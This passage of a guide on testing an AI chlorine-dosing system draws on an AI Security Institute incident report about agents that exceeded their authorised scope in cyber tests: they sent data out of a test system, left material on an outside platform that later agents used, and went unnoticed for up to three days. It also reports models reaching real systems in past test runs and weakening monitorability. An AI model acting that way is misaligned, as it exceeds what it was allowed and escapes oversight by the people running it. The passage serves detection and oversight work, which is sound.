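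### Detection and containment at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the capabilities of advanced AI models. In July 2026, some AI agents exceeded their authorised scope during its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains one of the few public measurements of how quickly people stopped a group of misbehaving agents.

The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within one hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

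Containment in an hour is a good result, but the agents' activity had begun up to three days earlier. A test that measured time only from the alert would have missed nearly all of the delay. AISI attributes that delay partly to its monitoring, which relied on a general system that detected the traffic afterwards rather than one built to monitor the tests as they ran.

The stop was also incomplete in the test plan's sense. Ending the runs did not remove material that agents had left on an outside platform, and later agents had found and used some of it. AISI had to work with the platform's owner to remove it. For a chlorine doser, the equivalent might be a setting that the AI system has changed in someone else's equipment.

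These are AISI's own figures, though it planned an independent review by the research organisation METR. In the tests, agents had internet access and some safeguards were switched off, so the incident does not show how often agents exceed their scope in ordinary use.

The works could measure its detection time by having a harmless program attempt something forbidden, such as editing the overnight limits, without telling staff when. The measured time would run from the attempt until somebody isolated the program. The works should run the test at night or at a weekend as well as during office hours.

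AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, which is close to retrospective validation. Anthropic did the same in summer 2026, reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and finding three in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The commentary proposes that every test record which version ran, with which configuration, who approved it and what had changed. If the works learns in June that a simulated sensor had the wrong scale in March, it can use these records to find and repeat the affected trials rather than having to discard the whole test.

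### Drills and retesting

The works should also include scored drills in its test plan, in which operators set the dose manually without the AI system. They might have to keep the outlet chlorine above the minimum and below 2.0 for four hours, during a simulated change in the river. An observer would record how long they took to find the correct dose, which readings they used, and whether they had to telephone an engineer.

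Most drills will fall on calm days, when almost any reasonable dose works, so the operators should practise handling storms on a simulator. During a live drill, the trip stays connected, and the doser can keep calculating doses and show them on a screen that only the observer sees. The observer can use these doses to decide when to end the drill, and can later compare them with the operators' doses. Each drill should end with a handback to test whether the doser resumes correctly.

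A real outage may last much longer than four hours. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests. If the works found an equally serious fault in its doser, the operators might have to dose by hand for two months. The works can check whether it has enough trained people for that from its staff rota, since a short drill cannot show it.

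Test results apply only to the version tested. When the supplier delivers a new model, the works can first replay last year's 7,300 proposals through both versions and examine the cases where the doses differ by more than, say, 0.2 milligrams per litre. It can then repeat the automated trials, which take 15 hours for 300 trials of three minutes each.

Replaying old data cannot show how operators will respond to the new version. A model that makes fewer errors may make unfamiliar ones, and operators who have learned that the old doser goes wrong when the river is near freezing will look for the wrong warning signs. Newer models may also be harder to supervise. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

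The compliance-testing paper does not specify how often to repeat experiments with people, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. The works could repeat the operator trials whenever a new operator joins or the screen, the sensors or the doser's typical errors change, and otherwise once a year. It could not repeat them for every version of a doser that retrains itself weekly, because 50 hours of trials would take more than a full working week. Installing a new version only four times a year would reduce performance somewhat, but the works could then test each version with its operators before relying on it.
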